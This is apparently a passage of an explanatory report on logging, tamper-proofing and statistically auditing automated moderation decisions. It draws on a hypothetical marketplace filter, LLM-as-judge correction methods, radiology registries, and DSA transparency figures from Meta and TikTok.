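Article 72 is closer to after-the-fact review. Under the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers must have a monitoring system proportionate to the risks, and must actively collect and analyse performance data throughout the AI system's lifetime. They must also write a monitoring plan. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance with a template. The article doesn't specify a sample size or an error rate, so it doesn't settle how much checking is enough.

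The logging articles take effect at the same time as the other postponed high-risk duties, but the starting date of Article 72 is less clear. The amending law (on EUR-Lex) postpones the chapter that contains the logging articles but not the one that contains Article 72. However, the postponed chapter also contains the rules defining high-risk systems, so it is hard to see what Article 72 could cover before those rules apply.

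These four articles don't require a log, a retention period or a monitoring plan for systems outside the high-risk category, such as an ordinary listing filter. A marketplace that logs nothing may comply with all four and still have no way to review its decisions. If it does keep a log containing personal data, data protection law limits what it may store and for how long.

### Keeping less about people

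A full log also contains a lot of personal information. Listings may include home addresses and photographs of people's living rooms, and customers may mention illnesses or debts when they write to a help desk. Under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, an organisation should hold only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and the possibility of a future review is a weak reason to keep every complaint indefinitely.

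datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* treats six months as a legal baseline for retention schedules under the Act. The marketplace isn't bound by that minimum and can set its own period. If complaints about counterfeits usually arrive within three weeks, it could delete descriptions and photographs after 90 days and keep versions, scores, actions and verdicts for two years. Its analysts could still compare error rates between versions, but nobody could reconstruct an individual decision from the previous year.

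It could also keep full inputs for fewer cases, such as all 20,000 daily blocks and a random 2% of the 980,000 published listings. That comes to 39,600 cases, about 4% of the total. Moderators could still estimate both kinds of error from these records and reconstruct any block a seller appeals. But when a buyer complains about a fake handbag whose listing was outside the 2% sample, they may no longer be able to find out what input the filter received.

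Restricting access reduces the risk without deleting anything. For live systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and keeping only a reference to it in the monitoring record. An engineer investigating slow responses then doesn't need access to customers' complaints.

Pseudonyms also help. The lamp-maker appears in the log as S-5518, and a separate, better-protected table links the code to her name. Moderators can find all 40 of her listings without learning who she is. The log still contains personal data, because anyone with the table can identify her, and her description or photographs may reveal who she is without it.

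Removing details automatically is riskier for review. A program that strips anything resembling an American postcode might delete "18650" from the lamp's description, and with it the reason for the block. Organisations should test redaction on known errors to see whether reviewers can still explain them. They also need to be able to check whether a system treats one group worse than another, which is difficult if they remove every trace of group membership.

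### Protecting the log from later changes

If the lamp-maker claims €700 in lost earnings, the marketplace has a motive to change the log. An engineer might also want to change it to hide a bad update, or an intruder to hide a break-in. Restricting who can edit the log helps, but usually someone still can.

Engineers can make such edits detectable with a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data. Changing a single letter of the data produces a completely different fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

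new fingerprint = hash(new entry + previous fingerprint)

If someone changes Friday's "blocked" to "published", the stored fingerprint no longer matches the entry. If they recalculate that fingerprint, the next one no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version with a checking program that reports the first mismatch.

Anyone who controls the whole log can rewrite entries and recalculate the entire chain, or delete the latest entries, and the log will still be consistent. To guard against both, the marketplace could send the latest fingerprint to an outside timestamping service every night. If it then rewrote Friday's entries on Monday, the log would no longer match the fingerprint sent on Friday night. Changes made before that night's fingerprint was sent would still go undetected.

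Outside evidence matters most in a dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that the integrity checks for AWS CloudTrail, Amazon's log of activity in its cloud, require users to trust Amazon, which is a problem if Amazon is a party to the dispute. For the same reason, the lamp-maker has little reason to accept the marketplace's assurance that its log is intact.

She can check her own entry without seeing anyone else's. The marketplace combines fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one remains for the whole day. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To prove that her entry is among a million, the marketplace gives her about 20 fingerprints, which she uses to recalculate the final one and compare it with the copy held outside the marketplace. *Right to History* (2026) cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which a proof for a log of 80 million events took only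 3 kilobytes.

Tamper protection can conflict with deletion because removing an old description breaks a chain that includes its text. The marketplace can avoid this by chaining only a fingerprint of the description and storing the text elsewhere. It should add a secret random number to the text before calculating the fingerprint, and delete that number along with the text. Otherwise, somebody could recover short details such as phone numbers by trying every possibility.

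None of these methods can detect an entry that the system never wrote. If the filter blocks a lamp and its server crashes before saving the record, the decision takes effect but leaves no entry in the log. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) examines this gap and measures the overhead of storing each decision's record durably. The marketplace could save each entry before it acts, which would add a short delay. It can also compare the number of blocks in its live database with the number in the log every night, which would reveal missing entries even if nobody had tampered with anything.

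## How is accuracy estimated from a sample of past decisions?

A random audit sample gives a good estimate of wrong blocks, which are common enough to appear even in a small sample. It gives a poor estimate of missed violations because they are rare among the nearly one million published listings.

Suppose the marketplace has improved its filter since the imaginary day when it knew every true outcome. The filter still blocks 20,000 of the day's million listings, but nobody knows how many of those blocks are wrong. Moderators review a random sample of 1,000 blocks and judge 50 to be mistakes. The estimated precision is therefore 95%, which means about 1,000 of the 20,000 blocks were wrong.

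A different random 1,000 might have contained 42 mistakes, or 60. For a share p found in a sample of n cases, the usual 95% range is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The margin of error here is 1.4 percentage points either way, so precision lies between roughly 93.6% and 96.4%. If the moderators drew many such samples and calculated a range from each, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true precision. Halving the width of the range takes four times as many reviews. The total number of blocks hardly matters. 1,000 reviews would be almost as informative if the filter blocked 200,000 listings a day.

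The formula accounts only for random sampling error, and it assumes that every block had the same chance of selection, so moderators who review only the blocks that sellers appeal can't use it. Sampling also doesn't help when nobody can find out whether a decision was right, as when a lender refuses a borrower who might have repaid.

### Why missed violations are hard to count

The moderators also review 1,000 of the 980,000 published listings and find 2 that broke the rules. That rate implies about 1,960 missed violations a day.

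The formula above is unreliable with so few errors and would put the lower end of the range below zero. Analysts can instead find the lowest and highest true rates at which 2 violations in 1,000 would not be surprising. These are about 0.024% and 0.72%, so the day's missed violations could number from roughly 240 to 7,100.

Recall is just as uncertain. The filter correctly blocked about 19,000 of an estimated 20,960 violations, which puts recall at 91%. Even if the 19,000 were exact, the range would run from about 73% to 99%, so the filter could be missing about a quarter of all violations or almost none.

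Reviewing more listings would improve the estimate, but slowly. To estimate the number of missed violations to within 20%, the moderators would have to find about 100 of them. That would mean reading some 50,000 listings, which would take more than 400 hours at thirty seconds each.

If a random sample of n listings contains no violations, analysts can use the "rule of three" to conclude with 95% confidence that the true violation rate is below 3/n. This limit is roughly the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring. If a share p of listings break the rules, the chance that 1,000 random ones are all clean is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. So even if a sample of 1,000 is clean, the system could still be missing about 2,900 violations a day.

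### Reviewing more cases near the threshold

The filter blocks listings that score 0.80 or more. Among published listings, one that scored 0.75 is more likely to be a missed violation than one that scored 0.02. Suppose 40,000 published listings scored between 0.40 and 0.80, and the other 940,000 scored lower. Moderators take 500 at random from each group instead of 1,000 from the whole set. They find 23 violations in the higher-scoring sample and none in the lower-scoring one.

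The raw share, 23 out of 1,000, would suggest more than 22,000 missed violations, which is far too many because the sample deliberately favours suspicious listings. To undo this, analysts count each violation as many times as the number of listings it represents:

estimated total = sum, over the violations found, of 1 / (chance of selection)

A higher-scoring listing had a 1 in 80 chance of selection, so each violation found there counts as 80. A lower-scoring listing had a 1 in 1,880 chance, so a violation found there would count as 1,880. The 23 violations found among higher-scoring listings give an estimate of 23 × 80 = 1,840. This method, called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, is right on average as long as every listing had some chance of selection and the marketplace recorded that chance.

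How much this helps depends on how well the scores predict misses. If the day's true misses were 1,800 in the higher group and 160 in the lower, the standard error (the estimate's typical distance from the true value) would fall from about 1,400 to about 660. With purely random sampling, the moderators would need more than 4,000 reviews to do as well.

But the design can still miss a large problem. By the rule of three, finding no violations in 500 listings from the lower group is compatible with a violation rate of up to 0.6%, or 5,640 missed violations. A single violation in that sample would have added 1,880 to the estimate, doubling it. This matters because the lower group contains the violations to which the filter gave its lowest scores, such as counterfeits from a seller who has learned which words to avoid. If moderators reviewed 5,000 of these listings and found no violations, the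 upper limit would drop to about 560. A marketplace that samples heavily near the threshold should still spend a good part of its effort reviewing listings far below it.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system in use at the image-sharing site Pinterest that estimates how much content violates policy. A machine-learning model guides random sampling, a language model labels the sampled content, and the system produces daily estimates with confidence ranges.

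Analysts also have to decide whether to count violations or views of violations. A listing for a fake handbag that 50,000 people saw does more damage than one that nobody opened, but each counts as one missed violation. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (Xu and O'Sullivan, 2026) weights content by the number of times users saw it. The marketplace could do the same by multiplying each violation it finds by the listing's views.

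### When reviewers make mistakes

So far the moderators' verdicts have counted as correct, but moderators sometimes misread descriptions, overlook details in photographs and disagree about what the policy means.

A moderator who can see that the filter blocked a listing may look for a reason to agree. A blind review therefore hides the filter's decision and score. But if the queue contains only blocked listings, the moderator knows the decision anyway, so the marketplace should mix blocked and published listings in one queue.

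Double review measures how far the verdicts depend on who gives them. Suppose two moderators independently judge the same 1,000 blocks. Both call 30 of them wrong, each calls another 20 wrong that the other accepts, and they both accept the remaining 930. They agree on 96% of cases, which sounds excellent. But two people who each picked 5% of the blocks at random would agree on 90.5%. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

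kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The moderators' agreement, corrected for chance, is (0.960 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Each moderator called 50 blocks wrong, and the other agreed on only 30 of them. A senior colleague can decide the 40 disputed cases.

Low agreement between reviewers often means that the rule is unclear. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) report their own agreement when selecting studies for a literature review. Two of them screened titles and abstracts with a kappa of 0.43. Kappa fell to 0.28 at the full-text stage, which they attribute to ambiguity in applying the criteria to borderline studies. A marketplace with similar figures should probably clarify its policy before retraining its moderators.

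High agreement doesn't prove that the verdicts are right, because two moderators who learned the same wrong rule will agree. The marketplace can check for this by adding seeded test cases, which are listings for which experts have already settled the correct answer. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes a related method, in which experts curate a stable reference set and use it to score every other reviewer, from large moderation teams to language models. Part of the framework's rationale is that a company can change a language model's instructions in seconds, whereas retraining a global workforce is slow and costly.

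### Correcting for known reviewer error

Seeded cases provide two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of wrong decisions that reviewers catch, and specificity is the share of correct decisions that they clear. If both are known, the Rogan–Gladen formula, which statisticians first used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, corrects the observed error rate:

true error rate = (observed error rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

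Suppose the marketplace's reviewers catch 90% of wrong blocks and uphold 98% of correct ones. They judged 5% of the blocks wrong, so the corrected rate is (0.05 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.88, or about 3.4%. If 34 of the 1,000 blocks were really wrong, reviewers would catch about 31 of them. They would also mark 2% of the 966 correct blocks as wrong, which is about 19 of the 50 errors they reported.

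The corrected error rate depends on the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and specificity matters most when errors are rare. If the true specificity were 96% instead of 98%, the corrected error rate would be 1.2%, and at 99% it would be 4.5%. If the marketplace estimated specificity from 200 seeded correct blocks, and reviewers wrongly marked four of them as errors, the true specificity could be between about 95% and 99.5%, and the corrected error rate between zero and 5%. With 2,000 seeded correct blocks, the range for the corrected error rate would narrow to between about 2.6% and 4.0%.

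It may take less work to have a senior moderator re-examine the 50 blocks that reviewers called wrong. This removes most of the false alarms but doesn't find the few wrong blocks that the reviewers accepted.

Analysts also can't apply error rates from one kind of case to another. If reviewers mistook 2% of legitimate published listings for violations, as they did with blocked ones, they would wrongly report about 20 violations in a sample of 1,000, but they reported only 2 violations. With these figures, the formula gives a violation rate of minus 2%, which is impossible, so the reviewers must be more accurate on published listings than on blocked ones.

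The formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is a general measure of reviewer quality called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one who guesses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends checking J before trusting any corrected figure, because the variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate grows with 1/J². If the reviewer is poor enough, the corrected estimate can be further from the truth than the raw one.

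### Using a language model as a reviewer

A language model could review all 20,000 blocks overnight, using the stored listings and the marketplace's policy. Suppose it classifies 7.0% of them as wrong. This figure isn't much use on its own, because the model may systematically classify more or fewer blocks as wrong than the moderators would.

The moderators have already checked a random 1,000 of the same blocks and called 5.0% wrong. The model called 7.2% of that sample wrong, so it overstates the error rate by about 2.2 points. Subtracting this from its figure for all blocks leaves 7.0 − 2.2 = 4.8%. Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference:

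corrected rate = model's rate on all cases − (model's rate on the checked sample − people's rate on the checked sample)

The result is close to the moderators' 5.0%. Any benefit would be a narrower range, and how much narrower depends on how often the model and the moderators agree on individual cases. Suppose that in the checked sample both called 40 blocks wrong, the model alone called another 32 wrong, and the moderators alone called another 10 wrong. The table compares three ways of using these verdicts.

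| Method | Estimated share of wrong blocks | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators' 1,000 verdicts alone | 5.0% | ± 1.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.8% | ± 1.3 points |
| Tuned version (PPI++) | 4.9% | ± 1.0 points |

The plain method barely helps, even though the model agreed with the moderators on nearly 96% of the sample, because it gives full weight to all the model's verdicts, including the 32 that the moderators rejected. PPI++ multiplies the model's contribution by a weight chosen to make the range as narrow as possible, here about 0.55. A useless model would get a weight of zero, and the estimate would use only the moderators' verdicts. In this example, the model's 20,000 verdicts improve the estimate as much as about 700 extra human reviews, which would take a moderator roughly six hours.

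*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods mathematically and in simulations. It proves that with large samples, prediction-powered inference gives a less variable estimate than the Rogan–Gladen correction. It also shows that for yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ with the best weight does as well as any method can under its general assumptions. For a marketplace that can have people check a fresh sample, PPI++ is the better default.

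These methods work only if the human-checked cases are a random sample of the cases that the model reviews. If moderators checked only the blocks that the model called wrong, they would never see the 10 mistaken blocks that it accepted. The methods also treat the moderators' verdicts as correct, so any errors in those verdicts remain in the estimate.

The model's error rates measured on one version of the filter may not hold for later versions. Fiedler tested whether error rates carry over by having language models grade two other models' answers to exam questions. The graders' quality was fairly similar for both sets of answers in mathematics, but in biology one grader had a J of 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's. When the same error rates were used for both sets of biology answers, the corrected comparison favoured the less accurate model with high confidence. An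 engineer who compares the R-57 and R-58 rule sets should therefore have people check a separate sample for each.

### How far do models agree with people?

Published agreement figures vary widely, partly because they depend on which people the model is compared with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 text summaries rated by two groups. One model's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the ratings of three experts, but only at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The crowdworkers weren't answering at random, since their combined ratings were reliable, but they seem to have been judging something different from the experts. A marketplace therefore learns little from a vendor's claim that its model "agrees with humans" unless those humans apply the marketplace's policy as its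 own experts would.

In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for language models, the average score from three model reviewers had a correlation of 0.78 with the average from three people. This is strong agreement, though it can't be compared directly with the correlation of about 0.71 between individual people, because averaging smooths out individual differences. The models also gave scores 0.21 points lower than people did on a five-point scale. This doesn't change how systems rank, because it affects them all equally, but a marketplace that wants to know its actual error rate has to correct for it.

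*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested more recent models on 5,003 judgements from seven public benchmarks. On the two sets with yes-or-no criteria, three fast, low-priced language models matched the human labels 70% to 80% of the time. That accuracy would be far too low for the marketplace to use without correction. A model that correctly judged 80% of wrong blocks and 80% of correct ones would label 23% of all blocks wrong when the true figure was 5%. Judging chemistry answers and health advice may be harder than judging lamp listings, so the marketplace would have to measure its own model's accuracy.

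Cost is a smaller obstacle. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a "decision model" that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of generating text. Running it on all nine of their test sets cost about six cents, and its accuracy was often close to that of the language models, which cost at least 16 times as much.

### When the reviewer shares the system's blind spots

A model reviewer is most misleading when it makes the same mistakes as the system it reviews. Suppose a marketplace's filter is also a language model, and both models fail to detect that "mirror quality" is sellers' code for a counterfeit. The reviewer will approve every such listing, and the estimate of missed violations will be too low.

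*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports this pattern in tests where one model graded others. When both models gave the same wrong answer, the grader marked it as correct. Each grader therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same provider or family. The paper recommends using true outcomes to measure the error separately for each pair of grader and graded model.

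A second model can share the first model's errors even if it comes from a different provider or has a different design. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the cases where Jev was most confident and disagreed with the human labels. The language models repeated Jev's answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on these cases, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated the errors too. Some of this agreement may come from unwritten conventions that the human raters followed but the models weren't given. Either way, an auditor who asked a second model would rarely have found the disagreement with people.

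Asking many models isn't a solution either. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models tended to fail on the same questions, so by a standard measure the whole panel was worth only about two independent votes. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the strongest models with weaker ones that made different mistakes improved accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points. A marketplace would probably gain more by paying for extra human reviews.

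Prediction-powered inference can correct for shared blind spots only if the human-checked sample includes some of the errors they cause. A sample of blocks realistically would, because about 5% of all blocks are wrong. But a random human check of 1,000 published listings would contain only about two missed violations, and possibly none with the "mirror quality" wording. Nobody could find the violations the model can't recognise from its verdicts on the other 979,000. The marketplace could test the model on known counterfeits from its fraud specialists, but those would only cover tricks that somebody has already discovered.

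### Taking labels from radiology reports

Organisations can sometimes avoid a separate review because somebody has already recorded the right answer for another purpose. American hospitals do this to check software that looks for problems in medical scans. The method could suit any system whose cases experts later examine, even if its errors are less serious than a missed brain bleed.

*ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) describes a registry run by the American College of Radiology (ACR). Participating hospitals send in the software's results and the radiologists' reports, with patients' identities removed. A language model extracts a finding from each report, and the registry compares it with the software's result. An example prompt in ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* asks whether the radiologist reports a brain bleed and allows only "positive" or "negative" as an answer. When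 the two results differ, a reviewer at the hospital can open the scan, the report and the software's output to find out why.

ACR calls the extracted finding "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has labelled the case for this purpose. The label can be wrong if the language model extracts the wrong finding from the report, or if the report itself is wrong or incomplete. Nirujan and colleagues, who discuss the registry in their review, warn that surrogate labels therefore add a new source of uncertainty to monitoring.

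*A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows how large these problems can be. Flanders and colleagues checked a commercial bleed detector against reports on 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals, using nine language models to read the reports. Two radiologists then read 1,726 of the reports, concentrating on cases where the detector and the models disagreed. The radiologists found 236 of these reports, or 14%, too ambiguous or incomplete to settle whether there was a bleed. The models also often classed bruises on the scalp as bleeding inside the skull, which Flanders and colleagues traced to the wording of the models' instructions.

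Newer models would probably read the reports better than the ones they used, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, but that wouldn't fix problems in the reports themselves. *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (2026) compared labels taken from chest X-ray reports with experts' labels of the same images for signs of an enlarged heart. The two sets of labels differed substantially, mostly because of how radiologists write reports, not because of errors in extracting the findings. For instance, a radiologist might not mention a condition that everyone treating the patient already knows about.

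Surrogate labels also aren't assigned blind to the automated decision. In the study by Flanders and colleagues, the radiologists could see the detector's result when they dictated their reports. If the detector missed a faint bleed and the radiologist relied on it, the report would agree with the detector and the miss would be counted as a correct result. A hospital that investigates only disagreements would never review that case. Reviewing a small random sample of the agreements would show how often this happens.

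Even a few wrong labels can make a good detector look bad. AuntMinnie's *CMIMI*, a radiology news report, describes an early test in which a language model labelled reports on 8,966 scans for blood clots in the lungs. By those labels, the detector found 80.3% of the clots, compared with 93% in the documents filed with the US regulator. The detector may have performed worse, but labelling errors alone could also produce a gap this large. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 scans show a clot, the detector finds 93 of them, and the language model wrongly labels 2% of the other 900 scans as showing clots. The labels would then include 18 false clots, nearly all of which the detector would correctly not flag, so it would appear to have found about 94 of 118 clots, or 80%. A hospital should have a radiologist check a sample of the apparent misses before it complains to the vendor.

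Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025) included such a check when they used a language model to monitor another bleed detector over 332,809 head scans. Flanders and colleagues report that Rohren's team manually reviewed the images and reports for 200 randomly selected scans that the detector had flagged. The language model had misread only one of those reports. The check covered only flagged scans, so it gives much more information about the detector's false alarms than about the bleeds it missed.

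### Breaking the average down by group

An overall error rate can hide a much higher error rate for a small group. Suppose the marketplace blocked 18,000 listings in English, 600 of them wrongly, and 2,000 in Polish, 400 of them wrongly. The overall error rate is 5%, but the rate for Polish listings is 20%, six times the 3.3% rate for English ones.

A random sample of 1,000 blocks would include about 100 in Polish, of which perhaps 20 would be mistakes. The estimated error rate for Polish would then be 20%, with a range of roughly 13% to 29%. That range is wide, but the rate is still clearly higher than for English. If only 200 of the day's blocks were in Maltese, the sample would contain about 10 of them. Even if all 10 were correct, the true error rate for Maltese could be above 20%. The marketplace can instead review all 200, then weight each verdict according to its chance of selection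 when it calculates the overall rate. This follows the EDPS's advice to choose samples that represent different groups.

Checking many groups creates false alarms. If analysts compare 20 languages with the average using 95% ranges, about one will look different by chance even if the filter treats them all alike. They should confirm a suspicious result with a fresh sample before changing anything.

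Reviewers can also be less accurate for some groups. A moderator with weak Polish may accept bad blocks, and a language model may misread slang common in one community. Using the average sensitivity and specificity for everyone would then hide the difference the breakdown is meant to show. Each important group needs some seeded or expert-checked cases of its own.

The groups worth checking depend on the system. Coombs and colleagues suggest comparing results by patients' age and sex and by the manufacturer of the scanner, since a detector may do badly on images from one machine. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital platform where no model can appear on clinicians' screens without a label that covers its performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity, and scanning protocol.

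Software developers rarely keep the records needed to compare accuracy across groups. Nirujan and colleagues cite a study of 85 open-source projects that used tools for fairness, privacy or explanation. The developers mostly logged training results and technical performance, and seldom logged performance by subgroup. A marketplace should choose the groups it wants to compare before it sets its retention periods, because it can't work out a listing's language once it has deleted the text.

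## What do published figures show about how well deployed systems are checked?

Few organisations publish how often their automated decisions are wrong. Social media platforms publish more than most because the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires them to report on content moderation. This means removing or restricting posts and accounts that break the law or the platform's rules. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, the reports must cover how much content a platform took down and how accurate its automated moderation was. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU report every six months, and the latest round came out in August 2026.

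Meta and TikTok report that more than 90% of their removals are correct, yet platforms reverse about 30% of the decisions that users appeal. These figures at first seem to contradict each other.

### Precision as the platforms measure it

*Digital Services Act* (2025), TikTok's post about its European report, put the accuracy of the company's moderation at 99.2% for the first half of 2025, when TikTok removed about 27.8 million pieces of content. TikTok presented this as an improvement on 99.12% six months earlier, but gave no margin of error for either figure. With simple random samples, it would have had to check about 100,000 removals in each period to tell a difference of 0.08 percentage points from chance.

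According to the trade site Global Dating Insights, TikTok later checked its automated decisions from the second half of 2025 and found that 97.6% were correct. This doesn't necessarily mean that its filters got worse, since the earlier figure covered its moderation systems as a whole.

Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. If 97.6% of those automated removals were right, about 2.3 million were wrong. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024. The cut may leave fewer moderators to hear appeals, but it doesn't prove that TikTok audits less, because reviewing a random sample takes few people.

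Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, first published its precision in December 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that more than 90% of Facebook's removals and more than 87% of Instagram's were correct worldwide that quarter. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives averages of about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes a method close to the sampling in the previous section, sometimes with two reviewers per item and a third to break ties. The estimate covers most but not all of Meta's enforcement.

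Meta also gives a more favorable figure, saying it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Like overall accuracy, this measure looks good even for a filter that removes almost nothing. Because people posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, a rate just under 0.1% would still mean hundreds of millions of wrong removals.

Meta counts its mistakes by measuring precision separately for each type of violation and then adding up the results, as described in its *False Positive Volume* (2025). Separate measurement matters because precision can differ between types. Suppose a hypothetical platform removes 300 million spam posts with 95% precision and 8 million violent threats with 70% precision. It has made 15 million mistakes on spam and 2.4 million on threats. Applying the overall precision of 94.4% to the threats would put those mistakes at only about 450,000.

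A quarterly average can also obscure a brief rise in errors. Meta disclosed in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug had more than doubled its wrong removals during a "very brief period" in late 2025, although its error rate was otherwise steady. The people affected had an experience much like the lamp-maker's, but the average for the quarter barely reflects it.

### What happens when users complain

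Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers the EU from January to June 2025. Users made about 2.25 million complaints about removed posts, and Facebook afterwards restored about 786,000 posts, or 35%. The table also gives figures for two other kinds of removal and three types of violation.

| What Facebook removed | Removals | Complaints per 100 removals | Restorations per 100 complaints |
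|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posts, all violations | 23.8 million | 9.5 | 35 |
| Posts: nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 13.7 | 55 |
| Posts: hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 21.4 | 12 |
| Posts: cybersecurity | 1.6 million | 2.6 | 94 |
| Marketplace listings | 10.1 million | 1.4 | 8 |
| Whole accounts | 108.7 million | 3.5 | 23 |

These rates are approximate, because some complaints and restorations concern removals from an earlier period.

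We can learn little about a filter from the success rate of complaints unless we also know how many people complained. Facebook reversed nearly all of the cybersecurity removals that users contested, but users contested fewer than 3 in every 100. The complaint figures don't show whether the rest were malicious links whose senders had no case or mistakes that nobody bothered to dispute.

The Marketplace row covers the closest real counterpart to this report's imaginary marketplace. Sellers contested 1.4% of removals and won 8% of those complaints, so Facebook restored about one removed listing in 870. Sellers won 54% of complaints when Facebook had decided there was no item for sale, but 3% when it had found an intellectual property violation. The low restoration rate doesn't show that the filter is nearly always right, because sellers may relist a wrongly removed item instead of complaining.

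Users can also complain when Facebook keeps up a post they reported. They did so 1.94 million times, and Facebook removed the post in about 10% of cases. These removals show some of the violations Facebook missed, but only those that somebody saw, reported and then complained about.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users across all platforms have appealed 165 million decisions internally since the DSA gave them that right. The platforms reversed 30% of these decisions, or almost 50 million. Meta reports a median of 0.9 hours to decide a complaint on Facebook or Instagram, so a user who complains promptly may lose little.

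Users can complain about a moderation decision only if they can find the complaint form. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* describes the Commission's provisional view that Meta's mechanisms for challenging moderation decisions don't comply with the law. If that view is right, some users may have given up on complaining or never tried, and Meta's complaint rates would understate how many people thought it had made a mistake.

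### How both figures can be true

Precision covers everything a platform removed, while the reversal rate covers only the removals that people contested. People are more likely to contest a removal they believe was wrong.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a platform removes 1,000,000 posts with 97.6% precision, so 24,000 removals are wrong. Users appeal 0.5% of the removals, or 5,000, and the platform reverses 46% of those, or 2,300. If every reversal corrects a real mistake, then 46% of the appealed removals were wrong, compared with about 2.2% of the rest. The platform can accurately report 97.6% precision while reversing nearly half of the removals that users appeal. The appeals correct fewer than a tenth of its mistakes, and 21,700 legitimate posts stay down.

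Now suppose the platform makes appealing easier, users contest 20,000 removals, and the platform reverses 6,000 of them. The reversal rate falls from 46% to 30%, although the filter is no better and the platform has corrected more than twice as many mistakes. Ranking platforms by reversal rate could therefore favor those that make appeals difficult.

Facebook's users complain far more often than the users in this example. If one in ten of its 23.8 million EU removals was wrong, in line with Meta's worldwide estimate for the following quarter, Facebook made about 2.4 million mistakes and corrected about a third of them after users complained. This is a rough estimate, because Facebook's precision in the EU may differ from its precision elsewhere.

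The same reasoning applies to the "automation overturn rate", the accuracy indicator in Meta's DSA report. This is the share of automated actions that Meta later reversed, and it was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. Meta warns that some restorations don't correct errors and that some errors never lead to a restoration, so the rate doesn't mean that the automation was 95.9% accurate. When Meta later measured precision from samples, it found that about one removal in ten was wrong. The two figures cover different content, places and periods, but we should expect a gap in this direction if many people never get their wrongly removed posts back.

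Meta also breaks down the overturn rate for ordinary Facebook posts by language, from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with English at 10.7%. The filters may be much worse in Maltese, or Maltese speakers may be more persistent in complaining. Overturn rates can't distinguish between these explanations, but reviewing a random sample of removals in each language would.

### Cases that reach an outside body

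Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent settlement body. The largest set of results here comes from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report*, which covers April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre, whose decisions aren't binding, examined the content in nearly 3,000 disputes and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. The rate was 52% for content the platform had removed and 63% for content it had left up.

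These percentages are not error rates, because the cases are far from a random sample. A user has to believe the platform is wrong, know that the Centre exists and fill in a form. The dispute must also fall within the Centre's scope, which excludes, for example, copyright and hacked accounts. Organisations also submit cases in bulk. Three civil society groups that work on hate speech supplied more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,100 cases about content left up, so the 63% figure depends heavily on which cases those groups chose to send.

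The rate also depends on whether default decisions are counted. When a platform doesn't supply the disputed content within 30 days, the Centre may decide for the user by default, which it did 7,378 times. Including those cases would raise the share of disputes that platforms lost from 59% to 88%. The Centre rightly reports them separately, since it makes default decisions without judging the content.

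The default decisions show some gaps in record-keeping. More than 5,000 of the eligible disputes concerned suspended accounts, and the Centre could review fewer than 150 of them. It had asked platforms for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, but they sometimes replied that they couldn't locate it or sent only the text of the user's profile. An outside reviewer can't judge a decision without the original input, just as a moderator can't with an incomplete log.

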